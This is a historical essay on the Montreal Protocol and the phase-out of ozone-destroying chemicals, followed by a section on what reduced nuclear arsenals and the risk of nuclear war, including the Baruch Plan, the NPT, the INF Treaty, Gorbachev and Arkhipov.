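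Switching away from CFC sprays was easy because pump sprays, roll-on deodorants and hydrocarbon propellants were already available and often cheaper. Mexican manufacturers switched largely to save money. But low prices alone were not enough. European companies sold CFC-free sprays in the United States while still selling CFC sprays at home, and in 1987 cosmetic and household sprays still made up more than a third of the world's use of ozone-destroying chemicals. The contrast suggests that the boycott and the national bans made a difference where they happened.

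The boycott and bans had only a temporary effect on total emissions. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues) shows that emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals grew steadily until 1975, stayed level until 1984 and then rose quickly from 1985 to 1987. While emissions were level, the use of CFCs in sprays kept falling, but producers made up the lost sales by promoting new uses, especially as cleaning solvents for electronics and aerospace. If emissions had grown by just 3 per cent a year after 1975, they would have been about 30 per cent higher by 1984. Slow economic growth may explain some of the difference, but the boycott and bans probably prevented a large amount of pollution.

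Replacing CFCs in aerosol cans did little to prepare for replacing them in refrigerators and air conditioners, which needed a different chemical rather than a different kind of can. Some manufacturers began looking for substitutes in the late 1970s. They expected these to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, so customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a freeze on the non-aerosol uses of CFCs, but industry blocked it. The Reagan administration, which opposed most new regulation, took office the next year, and manufacturers stopped their research.

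### The hole over Antarctica

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research into the ozone layer but did not limit CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station in early spring was about 40 per cent below its 1960s level. News reports soon called this the ozone hole.

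Scientists would probably have discovered the ozone hole within a year or two without the British team, because two other sets of measurements already existed. Shigeru Chubachi had published low ozone readings from a Japanese Antarctic station in 1984 without recognising their importance. Satellites had also measured the loss, but Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, says their software rejected the readings because they were so far below what the models predicted.

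The hole was alarming partly because no model had predicted it. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 without any visible effect on ozone. Then the ozone began to collapse each spring. Scientists later found that reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds, which form in the extreme cold of the polar winter, made the chlorine far more destructive.

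Farman blamed CFCs for the hole from the start, but many scientists still thought it might have a natural cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Proof came in March 1988, when the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists from several countries, attributed the hole to CFCs and related chemicals. The panel also reported that ozone had thinned slightly over North America, Europe and much of Asia.

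### Who got the treaty signed?

The European Community, then twelve countries, was the main opponent of limits on CFCs. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls that its governments worked closely with chemical companies such as Britain's ICI and France's Atochem. His team once came across an official Community instruction on Atochem's letterhead. Japan and the Soviet Union also resisted controls.

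American companies gave way sooner. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented about 500 producers and users, accepted the idea of international controls, three months before formal negotiations began. DuPont supplied about half of the American market, but CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, so it could afford to lose them. Unlike an American law, a treaty would also apply to its foreign competitors.

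Industry's acceptance made it harder for officials in Washington to claim that a treaty would be ruinous, but it does not show that DuPont was the driving force. Manufacturers had stopped looking for substitutes when regulation seemed unlikely and resumed when it seemed likely again. They were mostly responding to the prospect of rules that other people had fought for.

Benedick had stronger opponents inside his own government, where some officials tried in 1987 to weaken the American position and remove him as negotiator. They suggested people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, and the press and Congress ridiculed them. President Reagan then personally confirmed American support for strong controls. Some people have suggested that his own skin cancer influenced him. Meanwhile, Britain's turn at leading the European Community ended, so Germany, Denmark and Belgium, which all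 supported controls, led for Europe in the final talks.

Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, had spent years preparing for an agreement. The Vienna Convention was already in place, so negotiators could add binding limits to it. It is harder to tell how much depended on Tolba personally, since much of the praise for him comes from colleagues. Marco Gonzalez, who co-wrote the 2018 history, ran the treaty's secretariat.

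Benedick writes that the treaty was "by no means inevitable", which may well be true of a treaty in 1987. But if Reagan had sided with the opponents and the talks had failed, the Ozone Trends Panel would still have published its proof six months later, and the case for a treaty would have been much stronger. The EPA could also have acted alone, because a 1977 law let it regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger the public.

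European governments did change their minds. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, whose country had resisted most, helped lead the effort to strengthen the treaty in 1990, and the European Community phased out CFCs about a year sooner than the treaty required. Because these governments moved so far after the proof appeared, they would probably have signed some treaty by about 1990 even without the 1987 agreement. The negotiators of 1987 therefore most likely brought the treaty forward by one to three years.

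Even a two-year delay in the decline of CFC use would have mattered a great deal. The world was using roughly a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s, so factories would have made about two million more tonnes, and much of it would still be in the air.

### Would countries have cut CFCs anyway?

More basically, a treaty may not have been needed. A country that cuts CFCs pays the full cost, while every country shares the benefit, so each government is tempted to leave the work to others. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett showed that, in a simple model of this problem, treaties attract many members only when they require little more than countries would do on their own. The Montreal Protocol became a standard example of such a treaty.

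James Murdoch and Todd Sandler gave this view statistical support in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (1997). They found that countries' cuts in CFC emissions in the run-up to the treaty rose almost in a straight line with national income. Economists would expect this pattern if each country were buying as much protection as it wanted and could afford. Murdoch and Sandler concluded that the treaty's first targets were consistent with countries acting alone. They also pointed to a 1987 EPA analysis in which the benefits of cutting CFCs, mostly from avoided cancers, were far larger than the costs to industry.

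Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, challenged the data. Many of the emission figures were estimates that the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, made to fill gaps in the record. They overstated the cuts compared with the figures countries reported to the UN, and the gap-filling method seemed to have created the link with income. This can happen if, for example, the estimate for a missing country is based on the size of its economy. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the UN figures, the straight-line relationship disappeared.

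Murdoch and Sandler replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* (2009) that their figures were the right ones because they were what policymakers had at the time. They also warned that the UN figures could be misleading for large producers, which may have stockpiled CFCs before converting their factories. That warning is a reasonable caution about Wagner's result. Their first argument is less convincing, because the estimates available at the time may show what governments believed about one another but can't establish how much each country cut.

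Even accurate figures for those years would not settle the question, since companies may have cut CFCs early because they expected the treaty. Some began large reductions after the signing but before it took effect in January 1989.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, projected how CFC production would have changed without the Montreal Protocol. They used data on around 30 countries from 1976 to 1988 to estimate how production changed as countries grew richer. Production rose with income until a country reached about $16,000 per person in 1986 dollars, then began to fall. Most of the world's people lived in countries far below that level. Extending this pattern forward, they projected that world production would have tripled over the next fifty years.

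Tripling in fifty years requires growth of only about 2.2 per cent a year, so the projection is not extravagant. But it assumes governments would have gone on behaving as they did before 1988, when nobody had yet proved that CFCs were destroying ozone. After the proof, rich countries would surely have done more on their own. Poorer countries were less likely to, because they were only starting to buy refrigerators in large numbers and CFCs were the cheapest way to run them. One Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks that ozone was a "rich man's problem". The treaty probably made its largest difference to future production in countries like India and China. The early cuts that Murdoch and Sandler studied could hardly reveal that effect.

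### Did the treaty lead to new substitutes?

Chemists had known for decades about molecules that could replace CFCs, but manufacturers still had to learn how to make most of them cheaply, whether they were toxic, and which lubricants and equipment would work with them. Even so, a common explanation for the treaty's success is that manufacturers already had replacements ready. Eugenie Dugoua, an economist at the London School of Economics, tested this explanation by counting patents and scientific articles on 14 possible substitutes, most of them from a list the industry compiled in 1988. All 14 were either hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less than CFCs do, or hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do it almost no damage.

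Dugoua searched about 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million articles for every name by which the 14 substances were known. The search found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. Counts were low and flat until 1987 and then rose steeply. To allow for a general increase in chemical research, Dugoua compared the substitutes with 28 hazardous air pollutants, such as solvents, which have similar industrial uses but nothing to do with ozone. The comparison uses this equation:

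$$\text{Count}_{mt}=\alpha+\beta\,(D_m\times\text{Post}_t)+\lambda_m+\lambda_t+\gamma_t X_{mt}+\varepsilon_{mt}$$

$\text{Count}_{mt}$ is the number of documents that mention molecule $m$ in year $t$. $D_m$ is 1 for a CFC substitute and 0 for a pollutant in the comparison group, and $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 for years after 1987. The $\lambda$ terms allow for differences between molecules and for changes that affected all of them in a given year, and $X_{mt}$ allows for differences in the documents' topics. The remaining terms are a constant and random variation. The effect of interest is $\beta$, the extra documents on each substitute after 1987.

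From 1988 to 1992, the estimated increase in patents was about 21 a year for each substitute, almost 400 per cent of the pre-treaty average of 5.4. For articles, the estimated increase was about 13 a year, well over 500 per cent of the pre-treaty average of 2.2. The increase became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles.

These figures treat the 14 substances as separate cases, although about 40 per cent of the patents mention more than one of them. Dugoua therefore used a second method that counts each document once. It treats all the substitutes as one substance and compares them with a weighted mixture of pollutants, chosen because its patent and article counts had closely followed theirs up to 1985. By this method, patents rose by about 135 per cent and articles by about 180 per cent. The smaller estimates are probably safer, and they still mean that research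 more than doubled.

All four percentages appear in the June 2023 manuscript, which is dated three days before the journal accepted it. The abstract of the published article, *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025), contains the same conclusion but no percentages.

Dugoua also considered whether companies had invented substitutes earlier and kept them secret. If so, patent applications should have jumped as soon as the treaty made the substitutes valuable, but they rose gradually over several years. DuPont and another American company, Allied, filed some influential patents within weeks of the signing, which suggests they had a head start, but most of their patents came after 1989. Of the 566 companies that patented substitutes after the treaty, 87 per cent had not done so before. These newcomers filed 43 per cent of the patents.

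Patents also increased for six substitutes used only in industrial processes that consumers never see, such as precision cleaning. This is evidence against the possibility that consumers, rather than the treaty, pushed companies to act.

This is good evidence that the substitutes were not ready in 1987, but weaker evidence about the effect of the treaty itself. The proof that CFCs caused the ozone hole arrived six months after the signing and affected the substitutes but not the comparison group. Even a company with no consumer customers might have read the news and expected its own government to ban CFCs. Dugoua's estimate also includes the effects of everything that followed the signing, such as national laws and the stricter amendments of 1990 and 1992, so the 1987 treaty's share is unknown.

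Patents on these 14 substances also show only part of how the world stopped using CFCs. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15 per cent of the former uses of ozone-destroying chemicals had moved to HFCs or similar fluorine compounds. The rest had been replaced by quite different technologies, avoided by reducing leaks, or dropped because people could do without them. New molecules mattered most in refrigeration and air conditioning.

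### How a modest treaty became a strict one

The treaty's first targets were moderate. Rich countries had to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and companies could achieve much of that reduction without new chemicals by recycling CFCs, repairing leaks and replacing the remaining sprays. Later agreements required much larger cuts.

| Year and place | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1987, Montreal | Rich countries to halve CFC use by 1998; limits on halons, which are used in fire extinguishers |
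| 1990, London | Rich countries to end CFC use by 2000; controls on two more industrial solvents; a fund for poorer countries |
| 1992, Copenhagen | Deadline for CFCs moved to 1996; controls on HCFCs and methyl bromide |
| 2016, Kigali | Gradual reduction of HFCs, because they warm the climate |

A *ratchet* is a rule that starts modestly and then tightens in steps that are hard to reverse. Dugoua argues that the first step made the later ones possible. Once companies knew that every competitor would have to cut its CFC use, research into alternatives became worth paying for. The research lowered the expected cost of further cuts, so in 1990 and 1992 governments and companies accepted stricter limits that they had rejected in 1987.

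An earlier version of the study, *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021), expresses this as a simple model:

$$c_t=c_{t-1}(1-r)^{q_{t-1}}$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost of cutting one more unit of pollution in period $t$, $q_{t-1}$ is the amount that countries cut in the previous period, and $r$ is the rate at which they learn. If $r$ is 0.1 and countries cut five units in the first period, the cost of each further unit falls to about 59 per cent of what it was. Barrett's model left out this effect. With learning, a treaty that asks for only slightly more than countries would do alone can make a much stronger treaty affordable a few years later.

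The argument depends on the first treaty being binding. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, and threatened to extend the restrictions to products made with CFCs. A country that stayed out would find it harder to buy CFCs and might lose export markets. Companies therefore had good reason to expect demand to shrink, and once they had rebuilt their factories around substitutes, they had little reason to ask for weaker rules.

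Lower costs were one reason for the stricter limits, but in 1990 new scientific findings may have mattered more. Patents began to rise significantly only in 1989, which left little time for new chemicals to become cheap before governments met in London. The science had clearly changed by then. Researchers now calculated that merely stabilising the chlorine in the air would make the Antarctic hole permanent. Benedick attributes the stricter limits mainly to such findings.

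Early practical successes probably also made stricter limits easier to accept. In January 1988, four months after the signing, more than a thousand people attended a conference in Washington on alternatives to CFCs. The telephone company AT&T announced a replacement for the solvent CFC-113, made partly from citrus fruit, that cleaned circuit boards just as well. Car manufacturers, garages and environmental groups spent the year developing machines to recover and reuse the CFCs in car air conditioners. By 1990 negotiators had seen companies solve problems that they had recently called insoluble. Fear of further damage also made stricter limits easier to accept, and the available evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

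### The work of phasing CFCs out

After governments set the limits, thousands of engineers and officials had to find ways to meet them. Much of this work was dispersed and incremental, because each solution removed only a small share of the total. In 1988 Tolba set up expert panels to advise governments on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the costs. He let industry and military experts join the technology panel, especially those whose organisations had promised to stop using the chemicals. The panels published their findings without political approval.

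The experts often had the power to carry out their own advice. One chair of the committee on halons was the official responsible for ending the US Air Force's use of them, and the other headed a committee that set fire safety standards. They arranged the research needed to stop the release of halons in tests and training exercises, which had caused about 90 per cent of emissions. Governments then agreed that rich countries would stop producing halons in 1994, two years before the deadline for CFCs.

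In Thailand, a group of electronics companies found that multinational firms, including their own, used 80 to 90 per cent of the ozone-destroying solvents to make exports. The companies promised to stop using the solvents there within a year of stopping at home. Before regulators had approved an HFC for car air conditioning or it was on sale, car manufacturers jointly announced that they would adopt it, which gave chemical companies the confidence to build factories. Much of this account comes from Stephen Andersen, who helped organise many of the projects for the EPA and chaired one of the technical committees, so it may give voluntary cooperation too much credit. Most of the projects began after the Montreal Protocol was signed, when the companies knew that CFCs would become scarce.

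Poorer countries needed time and money as well as technical advice. The treaty gave them an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund to pay the additional cost of switching. It covered developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year. Trade restrictions made it expensive to stay out of the treaty, while the fund helped countries that joined pay for the switch. By 2009 every member of the UN had ratified the treaty. If Swanson and Mason were right that growth would have come mainly from poorer countries, the fund may have prevented more pollution than the original target for rich countries.

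The treaty's controls tightened more slowly for methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers used to sterilise soil. Its users had weaker substitutes and more political support. Governments added it to the treaty in 1992 and later set a 2005 phase-out deadline for rich countries. Strawberry and tomato growers in the United States argued that the alternatives did not work well enough, and the treaty allowed exemptions for critical uses. In 2005 the United States could still use more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. Exemptions shrank over the following decade, but the treaty still permits methyl bromide for killing pests in traded goods.

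The CFC rules also needed enforcement after the 2010 deadline for ending production worldwide. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues at NOAA, the US government's atmospheric agency, reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected, apparently because someone was making it again. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* (2023) traces part of the new emissions to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

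Investigators from a campaign group and reporters from *The New York Times* found that Chinese companies were using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The treaty's members appointed a task force, which concluded that unreported production for foam was the most likely source of the emissions. China acted against the producers, and emissions soon began to fall again. NRDC's *With CFC-11 Success Comes a Time to Reflect (Pt.II)*, by a member of the task force, credits the fall to international pressure as well as China's action.

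The recovery was partly luck. Governments report their own production, so only measurements of the air can reveal what they miss or conceal. NRDC points out that the monitoring network could locate emissions only in North America, Western Europe and East Asia. If the factories had been in India, scientists would have seen the global slowdown but could not have said where it came from. In *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) warn of unexpected emissions of several other controlled chemicals.

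### The ozone layer with and without these measures

The best-known estimate of what this prevented comes from a computer simulation by Paul Newman's team at NASA. In the simulation, production of ozone-destroying chemicals grows by 3 per cent a year from 1974, far more slowly than before. By 2020 the world has lost 17 per cent of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it has lost 67 per cent. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053, then almost vanishes within five years as the air there becomes cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060 the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in summer at the latitudes of Europe and the United States.

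The scenario removes much more than the Montreal Protocol, although people often describe it as the world without the treaty. Nobody in it receives Molina and Rowland's warning, so there is no boycott of CFC sprays and no bans on them. Production in 1987 is already about 47 per cent higher than in 1974, whereas actual emissions stayed level for most of that period. The scenario also assumes that nobody reacts for ninety years, even as the ozone layer visibly collapses. Governments would almost certainly have acted long before 2065. The 67 per cent loss therefore measures how dangerous unlimited growth would have been, and only a small part of it can count as damage the treaty itself prevented.

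Simulations that begin in 1987 come closer to isolating the treaty's effect. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (2015) mentions one that runs to 2100 and also finds very large ozone losses by the end of the century. Its own simulation covers a shorter period, over which continued inaction is more plausible, and estimates that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would have been about 40 per cent larger by 2013.

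The phase-out has also slowed global warming, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2010 the treaty was preventing emissions equivalent to about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That was five or six times the reduction planned under the first stage of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

The world now uses very little of the chemicals the treaty restricts. *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances* (2024) puts consumption in 2021 at 1.35 per cent of its 1986 level. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly. Solomon and colleagues report that the Antarctic hole has begun to heal. NASA and NOAA ranked the 2025 hole as the fifth smallest since 1992, although its size varies with the weather and several recent holes were large. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected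 that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica.

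## What reduced nuclear arsenals and the risk of nuclear war?

Tonnes of CFCs are a fair measure of how well governments protected the ozone layer, but there is no such single measure of progress on nuclear weapons. The world has far fewer warheads than in the 1980s, and fewer states hold them than American leaders once feared. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. These three outcomes had largely different causes, although admirers of a treaty or a leader often credit it or them with all three. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, was probably decisive in reducing the number of warheads. Many governments and inspectors worked over decades to keep down the number of nuclear states. The absence of nuclear war is much harder to explain, and luck probably played a part.

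### Warheads, states and wars

The world's arsenals peaked at more than 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). By January 2026 the total had fallen by more than 80 per cent, to 12,187. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026) estimates that Russia has about 5,420 of these, the United States 5,042 and China 620. But the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number of warheads available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on missiles at high alert, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

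In 1960 John F. Kennedy, then running for president, warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might be able to build nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. Nine countries have them today. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a collection of excerpts, adds that only three of the nine acquired them after 1970. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

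Eighty-one years without nuclear war are weak evidence that the risk was low. If the risk had been 1 in 200 every year, the chance of avoiding war for 81 years would have been about two-thirds. At 1 in 50, it would still have been about one in five. The record is reasonably consistent with either figure, and it is subject to survivorship bias because only people who escaped a nuclear war can examine it. Historians therefore have to study the occasions when war nearly broke out to judge what prevented it.

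### The plan for international control

The physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt about a nuclear arms race in 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb. In March 1946 an American committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson and the administrator David Lilienthal proposed to prevent one by having an international authority own every uranium mine and every plant that could make material for bombs. The authority would also supply fuel to power stations and inspect them. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains in a history of the plan that the authority needed its own technical experts, because an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats.

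President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the scheme to the United Nations. Baruch's one major change, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, was that any country that broke the rules would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no great power could veto. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later with a rival plan. At the end of 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block them in the Security Council, so they went no further.

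A more tactful plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the documents from his files summarised in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* give little sign that he would have stopped it. In October 1946 a scientist advising the Soviet delegation complained that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all inspection. Stalin then approved a proposal for international control, which made the Soviet position look better. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up the American ones.

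Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study this period for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* and judge that the failure was overdetermined. The Americans and Soviets distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by the middle of 1946 the American government had lost hope in the idea. One part of the scheme survived in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which inspects civilian nuclear plants to detect whether a country is diverting material to weapons.

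### The test ban and the protesters

The next important agreement came in 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, under water and in space. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had come close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba the previous October. In June 1963 Kennedy called for a new relationship with the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere. Negotiators in Moscow then took ten days to finish a treaty that earlier negotiators had failed for years to conclude.

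Lawrence Wittner's three-volume history *The Struggle Against the Bomb* (1993–2003) gives protesters much more of the credit. In 1954, radioactive ash from an American test in the Pacific fell on a Japanese fishing boat and sickened its crew. Researchers in St Louis later found strontium from such tests in children's teeth. About 11,000 scientists signed a petition against testing, and tens of thousands of people joined marches. Norman Cousins, a founder of the American campaign group SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and urged Kennedy to make the June speech.

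The terms of the treaty support Wittner's account. The three governments gave up the tests that spread fallout, which the public had been complaining about, and kept the underground tests their weapons designers wanted. If fear of another Cuban missile crisis had been the only motive, they might just as well have begun by limiting missiles. But protesters had been demanding a ban since the 1950s, so the crisis probably explains why the treaty came when it did.

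The ban made the air cleaner but did not slow the arms race. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before, and the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled by the mid-1980s.

### Why so few states have the bomb

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five countries that tested a bomb before 1967 promise to work towards disarmament. Ireland had proposed a similar agreement in 1958. The treaty became possible once the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted it, partly to keep West Germany from ever having its own bomb.

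Countries that don't want nuclear weapons are the most willing to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their restraint afterwards is weak evidence that the treaty works. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in 2016 and still found that members were less likely to start weapons programmes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced that it was leaving in 2003.

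Governments also used many other tools, and different ones worked in different places. Sweden had the scientists and the uranium for a bomb but dropped the idea in the 1960s, partly because its armed forces preferred to spend the money on other weapons. Japan and many European countries had less need of a bomb because the United States had promised to defend them. South Korea gave up a secret programme in the 1970s when Washington threatened to withdraw that protection. UN inspectors dismantled Iraq's programme after the 1991 Gulf War, Libya abandoned its own in 2004, and Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007. Exporters of nuclear equipment agreed on common rules so that buyers could not shop around for the weakest conditions, although smugglers often evaded these rules.

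Taiwan's programme shows how an individual could matter within this system. The United States had pressed Taiwan to stop in the 1970s, but scientists continued in secret. Chang Hsien-yi, a senior engineer who was informing the CIA, defected in January 1988 with evidence of the secret work. American officials then forced Taiwan to close the reactor the programme depended on. Chang's information mattered only because Taiwan relied on American protection and could not risk refusing.

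Nobody knows how many states would have built a bomb without these efforts. Kennedy was warning about countries that would be able to build one, and many of them never wanted to. The difference between the twenty countries in his warning and today's nine nuclear states therefore overstates what the treaty and the other measures achieved. They probably still kept several more states from building a bomb, and no single act accounts for most of that.

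### Gorbachev, Reagan and the missiles in Europe

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was the first agreement to reduce the superpowers' arsenals. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, a summary from the website Atomic Archive. Each side could at first make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year, something earlier Soviet leaders had long resisted.

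In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with three warheads that could reach any city in western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to station American missiles there while offering to negotiate. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* describes talks that failed repeatedly and began to progress only after Gorbachev took office in March 1985.

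By then millions of people had protested. In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg called on both superpowers to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Up to a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and voters in nine of the ten states that held referendums that year supported a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one, and no freeze ever took effect. The American missiles arrived in Europe in November 1983 despite huge demonstrations, and a year later President Reagan, who had opposed the freeze campaign, won re-election in a landslide.

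Wittner argues that the protests still changed Reagan's policy. In 1981 Reagan had offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. This "zero option" was partly an answer to protesters in Europe, and some of the officials who backed it expected Moscow to refuse. Six years later Gorbachev accepted much the same terms, and Reagan could hardly reject his own proposal. Reagan also had a personal reason to agree, because he hated the idea of nuclear war. In 1982 he told protesters that he was with them.

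Supporters of NATO's policy argue instead that the Soviet Union would not have given up the SS-20s in the treaty if Western governments had yielded to the protesters, because NATO would have had no missiles to trade. That is plausible for the years before 1985. But when Gorbachev came to power that year, NATO's missiles had been in Europe for more than a year without softening the Soviet position, so they were not enough on their own.

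Scientists influenced Gorbachev more directly. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista traces a network of Soviet and Western researchers who had met since the 1950s, often at the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs. The network included the Soviet physicists Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev. Western doctors and scientists encouraged Gorbachev to stop Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and to extend the pause several times, although the United States kept testing. In 1986 the NRDC, the group that had helped publicise the danger of CFCs, set up instruments near the main Soviet test site to show that outsiders could monitor a ban.

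The same network helped remove the largest obstacle to the INF Treaty. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev refused any deal unless Reagan restricted his plan for space-based missile defences. Soviet physicists argued that such defences would not work well and that cheap countermeasures could defeat them. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped this condition for a deal on missiles in Europe, and the two leaders signed the treaty in December.

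Evangelista attributes the timing of the scientists' success to the centralised Soviet system, in which an adviser who persuaded the leader could change policy almost overnight, but one without access to him could achieve nothing. Velikhov and Sagdeev had made similar arguments before 1985 with little result. Their later influence is evidence that dispersed effort mattered, since the network took decades to build, but that influence also depended on a leader who would listen.

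### What would another Soviet leader have done?

When Konstantin Chernenko died in March 1985, Gorbachev's main rivals were Viktor Grishin, the party chief in Moscow, and Grigory Romanov, who oversaw the arms industry. Both were more conventional. Archie Brown argues in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996) that nobody else in the leadership would have pursued anything like Gorbachev's policies.

The main argument against Brown is economic. The Soviet Union was spending a large share of a stagnant economy on its armed forces, and Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that economic decline would have pushed any leader towards retreat. Even the ailing Chernenko agreed in January 1985 to reopen arms talks, two months before Gorbachev took over.

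Gorbachev accepted terms that a shortage of money does not explain. He destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the Americans did, let foreign inspectors into Soviet bases and stopped demanding that British and French missiles count towards the American total. The treaty saved little money because it covered a small part of the arsenal. Another leader would probably have negotiated ceilings on new missiles, perhaps by 1990, and kept most of the existing ones. The case that Reagan was indispensable is weaker. Walter Mondale, his opponent in 1984, supported the freeze and would probably have welcomed the same offer, though a Democrat might have had more trouble getting conservative senators to ratify the treaty.

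The largest cuts came a few years later and only partly through treaties. The START treaty of July 1991 limited long-range weapons. In September 1991, a month after hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for an agreement. He feared that the Soviet government might lose control of its warheads. Gorbachev made a similar pledge eight days later. The American stockpile fell from about 19,000 warheads in 1991 to about 13,700 in 1992.

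Gorbachev tried to prevent the Soviet collapse that made these cuts urgent. But he had refused to use force when eastern European countries left the Soviet bloc in 1989, and most of the confrontation that had justified the weapons ended with the bloc. Without him, the arsenals would probably have remained much larger for at least another decade. This makes him a stronger case of decisive intervention than Kelsey or Nader when judged by the number of warheads, even after accounting for what scientists and protesters contributed.

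Dismantling the weapons took thousands of people many years. The United States paid for secure storage and for equipment to cut up missiles and submarines in the former Soviet republics. It also bought 500 tonnes of Russian bomb uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Russian plants diluted the uranium into fuel for American power stations between 1993 and 2013.

### Arkhipov and Petrov

People who believe that individuals have saved the world usually mention two Soviet officers. The first, Vasily Arkhipov, was aboard the submarine B-59 near Cuba on 27 October 1962. American sailors were dropping small explosive charges to make it surface and did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The air inside the submarine was hot and foul, and its crew had lost contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war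 might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. In Orlov's account, Arkhipov and the political officer calmed him, and the submarine surfaced.

Popular versions add that three officers had to agree to fire and that only Arkhipov refused. It is uncertain whether this rule existed, because the submarine captains later gave conflicting accounts of their orders. Another captain in the group doubted Orlov's story. Arkhipov said in 1997 that the worst moment came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired close by. An immediate dive would have left the crew believing they were under attack.

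Two other submarines in the group carried the same kind of torpedo, without Arkhipov aboard, and surfaced under American pursuit without firing. This suggests that Savitsky would probably not have fired either. Arkhipov may still have lowered the risk considerably, because a captain who has just shouted for a nuclear torpedo is more likely to fire one than the average captain. Even if B-59 had sunk an American ship, Kennedy and Khrushchev might have prevented a wider war, though both would have been under great pressure to respond.

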